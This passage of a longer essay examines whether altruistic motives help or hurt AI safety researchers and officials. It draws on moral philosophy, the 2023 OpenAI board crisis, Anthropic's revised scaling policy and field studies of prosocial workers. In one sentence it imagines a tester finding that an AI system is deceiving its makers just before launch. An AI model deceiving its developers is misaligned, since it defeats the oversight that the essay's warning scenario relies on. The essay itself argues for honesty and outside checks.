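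Disclosure can also backfire. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to reveal their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. An official should therefore hear from people with different backers, as well as having a list of her advisers' interests. If she owns shares in an AI company, she should leave the decision to someone who does not.

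## The view that altruism should set aims and rules should govern conduct

On the view that altruism should set aims and rules should govern conduct, a researcher's concern for others should help her decide which field to enter, which problem to take up and when to leave. In her daily work, she should keep her promises, report what she finds and follow her laboratory's procedures, without asking each time whether humanity would gain from an exception. For example, a researcher who chose AI safety because she cares about future people should still publish a result that makes the danger look smaller, because she has a rule against hiding results.

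This arrangement addresses many of the complaints that altruism biases judgement and leads people to exceed their authority, and an altruist can accept it for the sake of the people she wants to help. But if she follows the rules because doing so does the most good, it is not obvious why she should follow them when she thinks breaking one would do more good.

### Jack at Chartres

Robert Adams gave the idea its standard form in *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976). Act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Adams applied the same test to motives. On this theory, one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it is more useful to have.

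His example is Jack, an art lover on his first visit to the cathedral at Chartres. Jack meant to stay for the morning, but he is so excited that he stays all day. He will miss his dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and struggle to find a room. He is now looking at the carvings on the choir screen, which he doesn't much enjoy and won't remember well. He half knows that he would be happier on balance if he left, but he wants to see everything.

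Suppose that Jack gets 100 units of enjoyment from his day but loses 20 by leaving late. If he cared more about using his time well, he would leave promptly but enjoy the cathedral less, getting, say, 60 units. His absorption leaves him with 80 units rather than 60, so it is the better motive. Yet by act-utilitarian standards he acts wrongly by staying at the choir screen, because leaving at that moment would produce more happiness.

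Adams doubts that people can love something as much as Jack loves the cathedral and also care enough about their time to skip the dull parts, since a strong concern to get every bit of benefit tends to spoil enjoyment. The good parts of Jack's day don't justify the minutes at the choir screen, because his frame of mind causes both those minutes and his enjoyment elsewhere.

Adams also considers a version of the case in which Jack once worried too much about utility and took a course of "capriciousness training" to cure himself. Adams doesn't think this makes Jack's lingering just part of a larger right act, as hitting the ground is part of jumping from a burning building. Someone who has jumped cannot choose to stay in the air, whereas Jack could walk out of the cathedral.

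Some people in AI laboratories are like Jack. A researcher fascinated by how neural networks work may spend a week on a puzzle that has no bearing on safety. But if the same fascination helps her notice faults that others miss, she may do more good over a career than a colleague who asks every morning whether his work is the best way to help humanity.

But Jack risks only a missed dinner. Adams says it is useful to be guided by utilitarian judgements in actions of great consequence, and releasing a powerful AI model is surely such an action. His argument therefore gives more support to relaxing about small matters than to following firm rules about large ones.

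For rules, Adams suggests conscience utilitarianism, on which we have a duty to do something if and only if the most useful kind of conscience we could have would demand it. Such a conscience would object to shoplifting and petty lies even when they do almost no harm. Adams leaves open whether it would also object to a lie or theft that really did the most good. An altruist who thinks that a lie might prevent a catastrophe needs an answer to that question.

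### Railton, Hare and Parfit

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) separates what makes an act right from how a person should make decisions. His sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading the life with the best results, but doesn't calculate results every time he acts. Railton compares him to a tennis player who plays badly because he is obsessed with winning. The player learns to love the game for its own sake, and he wins more. He still wants to win and would drop the new approach if it stopped helping him win, but he doesn't think about winning during a rally.

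In another of Railton's examples, Juan and Linda have a commuting marriage and see each other every other week. One week Linda seems low, so Juan makes an extra trip, although he knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan does the wrong thing but may still have the best character available to him, because if he were someone who could stay at home and donate the money, he might be more cynical and self-centred, and do less good in the end.

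Railton disagrees with Adams's suggestion about conscience. He thinks that even the most useful conscience will sometimes demand an act that doesn't have the best results, and that such an act is wrong. He also rejects the idea that we should follow the best set of rules "though the heavens fall". So he could praise a researcher for being unable to lie while still holding that she ought to have lied on the one occasion when it would have saved the world.

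Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that Railton's account does not reconcile friendship with promoting the general good. Even if Juan never thinks about the general good when he is with Linda, he is disposed to end the marriage if it stops serving that good, and they think this disposition is itself the problem. Honesty raises a similar worry, because a minister who learns that his adviser will tell the truth only as long as truthfulness serves humanity will want to know when she thinks it would no longer do so.

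R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) gives rules more protection. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the critical level we work out which principles would have the best results if people absorbed them, and at the intuitive level we follow those principles. A being with unlimited knowledge and no self-interest, whom Hare called the archangel, could manage with critical thinking alone. People have limited time and information, and under pressure they easily persuade themselves that their own case is special. Hare thought they should do their critical thinking when they are calm and then stick to the principles they chose. An official who licenses AI models should therefore decide whether sham requests for documents are acceptable before she has to review a model that frightens her.

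Hare allowed people to return to critical thinking when their principles conflict. An altruistic official has a principle against deceiving applicants and another against letting people come to harm. She will often find that these conflict, because she can describe almost any temptation to deceive as a conflict between the two.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit took the separation of theory and motive furthest. He imagined Clare, who benefits her child out of love when she could have given a stranger a much greater benefit. Her act is wrong judged by its results, but she acts on a love that it would be wrong for her to lose. Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing. He also argued that a moral theory might be self-effacing, meaning that things would go best if nobody believed it. Railton makes the same point by imagining a demon who punishes humanity unless people adopt Kant's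 ethics. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase their old theory from human memory.

Neither philosopher thinks this would make the theory false. An insomniac who gives up trying to sleep still wants to sleep. An effective altruist could likewise conclude that she will help the most people if she stops thinking like an effective altruist at work.

### Motives that do not match reasons

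Adams himself thought that right motives and right acts must be related in a certain way in anything that deserves to be called a morality, and that the most useful motives and the most useful acts are probably not related in that way. If we test everything directly by its usefulness, we may therefore not end up with a morality at all.

Richard Yetter Chappell's *Adams' Critique of Global Consequentialism* (2020) suggests that the missing relation is a match between what moves a person and what makes her act worth doing. When the two match, she acts for the right reasons. Chappell imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless you become as vicious as he is, and who offers you a pill that will make you so. A good person would take the pill. Her new motives would be extremely useful, because they save the world, but still contemptible. Chappell concludes that useful motives and fitting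 motives are different things, though he grants that in practice the useful ones may matter more.

Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argued that people who are not moved by what they value live badly divided lives. In his best-known example, a friend visits you in hospital, and when you thank him you discover that he came because he thought it was his duty, so the visit loses most of its worth. Stocker thought that modern ethical theories force us either to act from motives that the theories don't recognise as reasons, or to act from the theories' reasons and lose goods such as love and friendship.

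Bernard Williams made a related objection. He argued that utilitarians cannot limit their theory to what makes acts right and leave out how to decide, because for them, the point of asking which act is right is to decide what to do. Adams replied that people with a conscience also want to know whether they acted well in the past, and that a utilitarian need not think it useful to ask which act is right all the time.

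Williams also held that thinking like a utilitarian is incompatible with integrity, according to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019). In one of his cases, George, a chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he refuses, it will hire someone who would do the work more zealously. If only results count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as one more item to weigh, when they are what makes his life his own. A researcher who thinks nobody should build superintelligence is in George's position if an AI company offers her a post that would otherwise go to someone more reckless. A rule against working on dangerous technology would let her refuse, but if she keeps the rule only because it tends to have good results, Williams would say she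 is still refusing for the wrong reason.

These objections are strongest for love and friendship, where the motive is much of what we value, as when a sick man wants his friend's affection. The reader of a safety report mainly wants it to be true. Motives and reasons also differ less at work. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes a strategy it calls subsumption, which treats concern for particular people as part of concern for the general good. A researcher can refuse to mislead a minister because the minister is relying on her and a false report would harm the people he is responsible for. Those are real reasons against lying, and they can motivate her without any calculation about the far future. Stocker's complaint would apply to her only if she privately valued the minister's trust merely as a means.

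### Integrity and considerateness

Several people close to effective altruism have tried to turn this philosophy into practical advice. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) proposed a test that he uses himself. He chooses the act whose consequences he likes best, but pretends that choosing an act causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it. Before he breaks a promise, he considers the bad consequences of the other person having known all along that he would break it.

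A researcher who reports a 5% risk as 30% to make a minister act fails this test. If the minister knew that she inflates her figures, he would discount this one and she would gain nothing. The test also rules out the licensing official's sham request for documents. If companies knew that she made such requests, they would challenge every genuine one in court.

Christiano answers the objection that nobody will find out by arguing that people draw stronger conclusions from misconduct that was unlikely to come to light. Suppose a researcher has a 50% chance of being exposed and would lose 40 units of trust if she were, an expected loss of 20. At a 5% chance, the expected loss would be only 2 if exposure did the same damage. But someone who learns that she cheated when she felt safe will wonder how often she has done it before, and may withdraw nearly ten times as much trust, which would keep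 the expected loss close to 20.

Christiano's version of integrity allows exceptions. He says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would reveal something he wanted to keep secret, and he treats breaking a promise as a downside to be weighed, though often a very large one. This worries people who want more certainty. The forum post *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* observes that we trust someone who abhors lying more than someone who merely doesn't want a reputation as a liar, and that we may be similarly suspicious of someone who values integrity only for its results.

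Six years later Christiano partly agreed. In a comment on *Integrity for consequentialists*, he still broadly endorsed the post but had more sympathy for moral norms that do not rest on consequences. He thought his earlier attempts to squeeze them into a consequentialist justification had involved some motivated reasoning. He was also less willing to retaliate against people who wronged him. He still called plain integrity an unusually robust conclusion.

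*Considering Considerateness* (Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) argues that altruists should be more considerate than ordinary morality requires. Considerateness here means being guided, in personal dealings, by how other people would like to be treated, and it includes honesty. A single considerate act usually does little direct good. Its indirect effects can be much larger for a member of a close community with an important aim, because her conduct affects her own standing, trust among her colleagues, the community's reputation and, to a lesser extent, trust in society at large. A charity that shows donors only its good results may raise more money this year, but it makes donors less likely to believe other charities.

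They suspect that effective altruists should be much more honest than common decency requires, and should volunteer the important arguments against their own views. So the researcher would include the best reasons for thinking the model safe in her memo to the minister. The official would tell an applicant that she considers the tests inadequate, even though the law obliges her to grant the licence.

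Character matters more than any one test of conduct in Schubert and Caviola (2023), *Virtues for real-world utilitarians*. They recommend that utilitarians keep the ordinary virtues, such as honesty and kindness, and add six others:

- moderate altruism, which means giving up a good deal for others but not nearly everything;
- moral expansiveness, or concern for people and animals far away in place or time;
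- a focus on effectiveness;
- truth-seeking;
- collaborativeness, including compromise with people who hold other moral views;
- determination.

They prefer moderate to extreme altruism for practical reasons. Someone who feels obliged to give away everything she earns in effect faces a 100% tax rate, so she may stop trying to earn more, or burn out. They also cite evidence that the best charities do at least a hundred times as much good as typical ones, so most people can do more good by choosing better charities than by sacrificing more. A safety researcher can therefore take her holidays, as long as she promptly drops any project that turns out not to matter.

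Schubert and Caviola say people may favour their own families in private life but not at work, so an official may save for her children's education but may not steer a contract to her brother. They oppose lying and stealing for good ends, because other people would have to take burdensome precautions and would stop trusting utilitarians. They also advise against acts that other reasonable moral views condemn, "unless it is strictly necessary". An altruist who expects a catastrophe will probably think that her case meets this exception.

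### When the stakes look highest

All this advice rests on the harm done by ignoring it, chiefly the loss of trust. People who believe that 10¹⁴ future lives depend on AI may think that no loss of trust could outweigh those lives, so the advice would fail to restrain them when they were most tempted to ignore it.

The size of the future does not have this effect by itself. Let *V* be the value of avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose that breaking a rule would raise the chance of avoiding it by *g*, and that the resulting distrust would lower the chance by *l*, because officials would ignore later warnings and laboratories would stop sharing information. Breaking the rule does more good only if

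*gV* > *lV*,

which is the same as *g* > *l*. *V* cancels out, so it makes no difference whether eight billion lives are at stake or 10¹⁴. An altruist who sets all those lives against her own good name has left most of the cost out of her calculation.

A deadline is a greater threat to the rule. Suppose a lie would raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, and the distrust it caused would lower that chance by 0.3 points for every year until the decisive moment. If that moment is ten years away, the distrust lowers the chance by three points, which outweighs the gain. If it is two years away, the distrust lowers the chance by only 0.6 points, so the lie helps overall. Many people in AI safety think it urgent to have an impact in the next few years, and Schubert and colleagues concede something close to this argument when they say that considerateness matters relatively less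 to people who hold that view.

A good reply to the argument from deadlines is that trust may matter most at the end. If a tester finds just before a launch that a system is deceiving its makers, her warning will help only if the people in charge believe her. A field whose members start lying when they think time is short will have lost the credibility it needs at that point. Each year of lost trust would then do more harm as the deadline approached, and two such years might do as much harm as ten.

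People are also poor at recognising real exceptions. Altruists might be tempted to break an important rule on 1,000 occasions, when breaking it would be best on only ten of them. If they judge correctly 90% of the time, they will break the rule on nine of those ten occasions but also on 99 of the other 990, so only one violation in twelve will be justified.

This is a strong argument for keeping the rule, unless each justified violation does more than 11 times as much good as an unjustified one does harm. Someone who thinks she is preventing extinction will easily believe that the good is that large. She estimates the benefit with the same judgement that produced the 99 mistakes, so if she alone decides when the rule applies, she will set it aside when she most needs it. Karnofsky points out that effective altruists are moderate people who don't really maximise, which is somewhat reassuring,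 but moderation is hard to keep up in an emergency.

The natural remedy is to give somebody else a say, which also protects against the unilateralist's curse. Railton favoured institutions for a different reason, which was that he thought supporting better ones usually achieves more than "free-lance good-doing". After an earthquake in a country with no organised disaster relief, everyone may have to stop what they are doing and help, but where a good public system exists, amateurs mostly get in the way. AI companies have tried several ways of giving others a say.

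### The OpenAI board in 2023

OpenAI's founders gave control of the company to a nonprofit board whose duty was to its mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public and staff almost no details.

Within three days Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

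When the directors dismissed Altman, they used a power that the company's constitution gave them and did not break a rule for the sake of humanity. Many commentators blamed effective altruism for the dismissal, because two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to it. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes.

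The board could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his dismissal put the deal at risk. But an employee who cared only about humanity could also have signed the employees' letter, because she thought a mass move to Microsoft would leave the technology with no nonprofit control. The directors gave her little evidence for their decision.

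This kind of check therefore depends on the motives of people it gives no formal power. If a few hundred employees had cared enough about the board's independence to wait for an explanation, the threat to leave would have been much weaker.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic tried to bind itself with a written policy. Its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

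The company gave two main reasons, competition and politics. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argues in its new policy that if a careful developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost quotes the company's complaint that governments now put competitiveness and growth first, and that discussion of safety has made little headway at the federal level in the United States.

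According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relays a *Time* report, Amodei and the board unanimously approved the change, and Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review.

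Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member defending the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Homer's Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. This works because other people control the ropes, whereas Anthropic's own board could vote to release the company from its commitments.

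The argument about competition may still be correct. If a lone pause would merely let a more reckless company take the lead, an altruist should not want one. Critics can answer that this competition was foreseeable, since Anthropic already had powerful competitors in 2023. Its first policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and ordinary commercial rivalry falls far short of that. PC Gamer's report is openly sceptical that the change makes anyone safer.

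Christiano's test gives a more precise criticism. The test is what the pledge would have been worth if everyone had known in 2023 that Anthropic would withdraw it once rivals pressed ahead. Employees who joined because of the pledge, and officials who thought at least one company would stop, would have relied on it less. Anthropic could have avoided this criticism by stating the condition at the start, though a promise to pause only if others did too would have impressed fewer people.

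In Anthropic's favour, it changed the rule openly and gave its reasons, when it could have kept the wording and quietly lowered its standard for an adequate safeguard. Policies like the old pledge also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI, and a company's board cannot repeal those laws. How much the reversal counts against Anthropic depends partly on how close it was to having to pause. Hare would approve of revising a principle at a calm moment, but not of revising it because it was about to apply, and outsiders cannot easily tell which Anthropic did.

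### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies take in evaluators from outside organisations, coordinate on the pace of development and work towards global cooperation. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

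As of early October, neither company appears to have announced which organisations will send the evaluators, what the evaluators may see or what will happen if they object to a release. On 29 September both companies and four others signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Embedded evaluators could find out about the tests a company decides not to run, which outsiders never learn about. Neither the OpenAI board nor the pause pledge addressed this problem. An evaluator working inside the company can ask why a team dropped an awkward follow-up. But if she can only watch, the company may listen to her and launch anyway. If the company pays her and can dismiss her, she has a reason to object less often. She may also come to share the staff's hopes, and a check by people with the same bias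 as the staff is much less useful. Close supervision can also weaken the staff's own sense of responsibility, an effect economists call crowding out.

Some of these weaknesses have easy remedies. An independent body could pay the evaluators and move them between companies every year or so. The companies could agree in advance to let evaluators publish objections before a release, with company consent needed only for details that would help an attacker. A company that later withdrew this right would have to do so publicly, and people would wonder what objection it expected.

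Evaluators would also make it easier for altruistic staff to keep the rules. At present, a researcher who thinks her managers are ignoring a dangerous result can feel that she must either stay silent or leak it, and she will be tempted to leak it if she believes humanity is at risk. If she could take the result to an evaluator with the right to publish an objection, she could act on her concern without breaking her word, and someone with no stake in her theory would check whether she was right.

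## What studies of altruistically motivated workers and officials show

Researchers have studied village health workers, students who want government jobs and applicants to the police to test whether altruists do better work. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI safety researchers or the officials who regulate AI, so conclusions about them have to rest on studies of quite different jobs.

### Career posters in Zambia

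In 2010 Zambia's government created a civil-service post, the community health assistant, to replace the informal workers that churches and charities had provided in remote villages. Assistants could later train as nurses or clinical officers, and a new nurse earned almost twice as much as an assistant. The health ministry feared that this prospect would attract ambitious people who cared little about their neighbours.

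*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) compared two recruitment posters, each used in a random half of 48 districts. One asked whether readers wanted to serve their community. The other told them to boost their careers and listed the better jobs they could move on to. The researchers wanted to isolate what kind of person each poster attracted from any effect the hope of promotion has on how hard people work, so they had all the recruits train together for a year and hear the same facts about promotion.

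They measured ability mainly by school exam results. To measure prosociality, or concern for others, they asked applicants whether they expected to stay in the community and which picture best showed how far their interests overlapped with the community's. Among the 1,585 people who came for interview, those who had seen the career poster had better exam results, averaging 24.8 points against 23.3. They scored slightly lower on prosociality, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

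Local panels then chose two people for each village, giving most weight to exam results. The career recruits still had better exam results (27.2 against 25.6), but both groups now had the same prosociality score. Over the next 18 months the career recruits each made about 94 more household visits, an increase of 29%. Births at health centres were 30% higher in their districts, and the share of young children who were underweight was about five percentage points lower than the 21% in the other districts. The evidence on underweight children is weaker than the evidence on visits (the p-value is between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on the method), but the health measures taken together were clearly better in the career districts.

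Ashraf and colleagues explain with a simple model why the panels did not have to choose between ability and concern. Able people can earn more elsewhere, so those who still apply for a village health job must care a good deal about the village. Let *a* be a person's ability, *s* her concern for the community on a scale from 0 to 1, and *M* the material benefits of the job. If we set the constants in their example to 1, and ignore the cost of applying and the chance of rejection, the job is worth *s*² + *as* + *M* to her and her best alternative is worth *a*² + *a*. She applies if

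*s*² + *as* + *M* > *a*² + *a*.

The table shows the highest ability at which someone would still apply.

| Concern for the community (*s*) | Low benefits (*M* = 1) | High benefits (*M* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 |

Better benefits attract more selfish people, but only those of middling ability. Nobody with an ability above 1.41 applies when benefits are low, and when benefits are high, the applicants above that level all have a concern of at least 0.68. A panel that picks the ablest applicants will therefore hire people who care, even if it never asks about their motives. If it chose at random, it would get more selfish recruits than it did when benefits were low.

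The prosociality score is a weak point in the study. Someone who loves her village but expects to leave it will score low, and an ambitious person is more likely to expect to leave. The measured traits also explain only 44% of the difference in visits, so the career poster may have attracted people with some other useful quality. Recruits who answered the community poster may have been put off when they learned that the job was part of a career ladder, though they were no more likely to leave the job. Few assistants moved up anyway, and by 2019 the ministry had records of only five of the 307 applying for higher training.

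### Pay leaflets in Uganda

A similar experiment in Uganda had a less reassuring result. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters. Promoters are not paid for visiting households and checking on pregnant women, but they earn money by selling goods such as soap and painkillers. Existing promoters earned between 7,000 and 200,000 shillings a month (about $2 to $59), so a recruitment leaflet could truthfully mention a high or a low figure. Deserranno (2019), for *Financial Incentives as Signals*, distributed leaflets that gave the top figure in some villages, the bottom figure in others, and 30,000 shillings in a third group.

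About 4,900 women took part in the recruitment experiment. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that the high earnings figure attracted an average of three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the low figure. But women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the high figure. The women BRAC hired in villages where the high figure was advertised were also about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years, and they carried out fewer pregnancy checks.

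Deserranno thinks the leaflets changed what women believed about the job, and those who cared about health apparently concluded that BRAC was looking for saleswomen. In a separate experiment with 6,845 women, 40% of the comparison group thought that making money came before improving health in the promoter's job, and this share was seven percentage points higher among those who saw the high figure. In a blog post, *Does higher pay attract better applicants*, she says that the hours and difficulty women expected did not change.

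Some of the women may have quit because their earnings disappointed them. A promoter whose leaflet mentioned 200,000 shillings, and who then earned 10,000, had a good reason to quit whatever her motives. Ashraf and colleagues cite Deserranno's study as evidence that people leave when they earn less than they expected. But motives also mattered in her data. Before starting, the women could make a private donation to a health charity, and those who gave one standard deviation more were eight percentage points less likely to drop out. For women with experience as health volunteers, the figure was 11 points.

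The two experiments seem to support opposite advice, but they differed in several ways. The Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people for each post and could take the most able, whereas BRAC had two or three applicants per post and could not hire altruists who had not applied. Both Zambian posters clearly described a health job, and promotion within a health ministry also gives people more chance to help others. The Ugandan job was new to the villages and half commercial, so the pay was one of the few clues to its purpose. Ashraf and colleagues also mention an experiment in Mexico by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, in which higher salaries attracted better-qualified but no less prosocial candidates for government jobs.

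So an employer who wants altruists does not have to offer low pay, but should be careful about what applicants might infer about the job from the pay. An AI laboratory that advertises a safety post by describing the value of its shares could put off the same kind of person that BRAC's leaflet did.

### Dice in Copenhagen and Bangalore

A hard-working official can still be dishonest. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues tested whether honest people choose government work in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the world's least corrupt countries. In 2014 they invited 3,000 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen to take an online survey, and 862 gave usable answers. About 60% of administrators in Denmark's central government have a degree in one of these subjects or a closely related one.

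The students played 40 rounds of a guessing game. In each round a student thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on the screen, and then reported what her guess had been. A correct guess earned about 33 cents. Nobody could ever prove that she had lied, but an honest player guesses right only one time in six. If she reports *Y* correct guesses, the researchers estimate the share of rounds in which she cheated as

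(6/5) × (*Y*/40 − 1/6).

Someone who claims 20 correct guesses has an estimated cheating rate of 40%, close to the average of 42%. About one student in six hardly cheated, and about one in five cheated almost every time.

Students who put public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for other students. Altruism seems to be part of the reason. At the start of the survey, students received about $2.50 and could give any part of it to charity. The researchers estimated that students who gave it all away cheated 24 percentage points less than those who gave nothing, and were 14 points more likely to want a public career. Students who ranked pay among the most important features of a job cheated more and were less likely to want a public career. When the researchers controlled for donations and interest in pay, the difference in cheating between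 students who wanted public careers and the others shrank by 30%.

They also asked students which sector they would choose at different salaries. Danish graduates can earn about 5,000 kroner (roughly $830) more a month in the private sector. Students who would choose the public sector despite that difference cheated nine points less than those who would not. When the private sector paid 20,000 kroner more, the gap was 12 points. The pattern reversed when the public sector paid at least 10,000 kroner more. Low public pay may therefore help keep Danish government honest by leading the people who care most about money to work elsewhere.

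These are students' stated preferences about imaginary salaries. By the end of 2017, the researchers could check the real jobs of 155 of them. The relationship with cheating was about as strong as before, but not statistically significant with so few people. Only 29% of invited students took part, but using university records to adjust for differences between participants and everyone else did not change the result.

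In India the pattern was the opposite. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang's *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017) describes a similar dice game with university students in Bangalore. Students who cheated more were more likely to want a government job, and so were those who were less generous in other games. Selecting applicants by ability would not have made the pool more honest. Barfort and colleagues also cite an experiment at two other Indian universities, which found more dishonesty at the one that prepares students for public service. Another experiment they cite, in Indonesia, found no relationship.

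One explanation is that public jobs in many poorer countries pay considerably more than private ones and so attract people who want money. Corruption may also attract people who hope to profit from it. The Danish and Indian experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the two countries differ in public-sector pay, corruption and many other ways. But they do show that public-spirited people do not always end up in public service.

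Hanna and Wang also gave the game to real government workers, and those who cheated in it were more likely to behave corruptly at work. Nikolaj Harmon, one of the Danish researchers, said in CPH Post's *Finance sector attracts dishonest students, study finds* (2019) that people who cheated more in the game were also more likely, for example, to skip work and claim they had been there to get paid. This makes it more plausible that lying about dice is some indication of how people will behave in office.

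Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2019) studied applicants to the German police. In a game where one player entrusts money to another, the applicants returned a larger share than non-applicants did. They also spent more of their own money to reward cooperation and punish selfishness between other players. A willingness to punish is useful in the police, but it could also make an official overzealous. The games did not measure how well the applicants later did their jobs.

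### Public service motivation

Researchers in public administration usually use questionnaires to measure public service motivation, the wish to serve the public through one's work. A typical questionnaire covers compassion, commitment to the public interest and willingness to make sacrifices. Someone who likes making policy or has a strong sense of duty can also get a high score, so the questionnaire does not measure altruism alone.

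In a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies, Warren and Chen (2013) found that more altruistically motivated officials performed better, though the relationship was small. Another meta-analysis, by Homberg, McCarthy and Tabvuma (2015), found that such officials were also more satisfied with their jobs. The small relationship with performance is of little use for choosing between two candidates. If the correlation were 0.2, someone with unusually high motivation, one standard deviation above average, would be expected to perform only a fifth of a standard deviation better than average.

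Many of the underlying studies also had officials rate their own performance in the same questionnaire that measured their motivation. Officials who like to think well of themselves will report both a strong desire to serve and excellent work, which produces a correlation even if the desire has no effect on the work. Success at work may also make people feel more committed to the public.

In an experiment published in 2013, Nicola Bellé randomly assigned 90 nurses at an Italian public hospital to different groups and asked them to assemble surgical kits for a former war zone. Nurses did more and better work if they had first met someone who had benefited from such kits, or had spent time thinking up reasons why the project mattered. These results suggest that an employer can strengthen a useful motive in its existing staff. They are weaker evidence of how long the effect lasts, and AI safety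 researchers cannot meet the future generations who might benefit from their work.

In *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues studied 441 people preparing for public jobs in Denmark. Those who reported higher public service motivation on a questionnaire cheated much less in a dice game. The game did not depend on what people said about themselves, so their questionnaire answers were evidently more than boasting.

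Strong motivation can also harm the people who have it. Van Loon, Vandenabeele and Leisink (2015) found that the effect on Dutch public employees depended on the job. In organisations that try to change people's lives, such as schools and hospitals, highly motivated staff were more prone to burnout if they thought their jobs gave them a great chance to help society. The researchers suggest that such people sacrifice too much of themselves. In organisations that mainly process cases, motivated staff did worse when they saw little chance to help. An AI safety researcher could face both problems if she thinks her field could save everyone but her own project is achieving nothing.

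The Dutch study was a one-time survey, so it cannot prove that motivation caused the burnout. But its results fit other researchers' findings about zookeepers who neglect their own health for the animals.

Carina Schott and Adrian Ritz (2018) argue that public service motivation can also lead people to break rules for good ends. A benefits officer might ignore a missing document because she knows that the family needs the money. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking officials what they would do in imagined cases, so nobody knows how often motivated officials break real rules. The possibility is compatible with the Danish results because the students who cheated at dice kept the money. Someone who would never steal from the state may still be willing to bend its rules to help a stranger.

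### Fines, payments and inner motives

If altruism is useful, employers and governments should avoid accidentally crowding it out with payments, penalties or close supervision. In the best-known example of crowding out, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3, for being more than ten minutes late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those centres, while the other four saw no such change. The six centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, but parents kept coming late just as often.

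The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini, who published the study in 2000, also offered a less psychological explanation. Parents may have worried that a centre would do something drastic if they were often late, such as refusing to keep their child, in which case the $3 fine showed them that it would not. Governments that regulate AI could make the same mistake by setting a penalty so small that companies learn they have little to fear.

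In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini sent pairs of secondary-school pupils to collect for charity. Pairs who heard only a speech about the importance of the cause collected an average of 239 shekels. Those who were also promised 1% of the total, paid by the researchers, collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219. The larger payment brought collections most of the way back to the level of the unpaid pairs, but not above it.

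Later reviews show that crowding out is common but far from universal. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) surveyed 50 experiments on incentives and concern for others, and found that incentives sometimes strengthened this concern but more often weakened it. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, in *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, report a field experiment with agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone. Financial incentives and monitoring by local communities both made a difference, with little crowding out, but attempts to improve recruitment produced no positive results.

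Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) combined 183 samples with more than 200,000 people and found that intrinsic motivation, the desire to do a task for its own sake, predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Intrinsic motivation is not the same as altruism, but the result suggests that paying a bonus for each completed safety test would do more to increase the number of tests than to make them careful.

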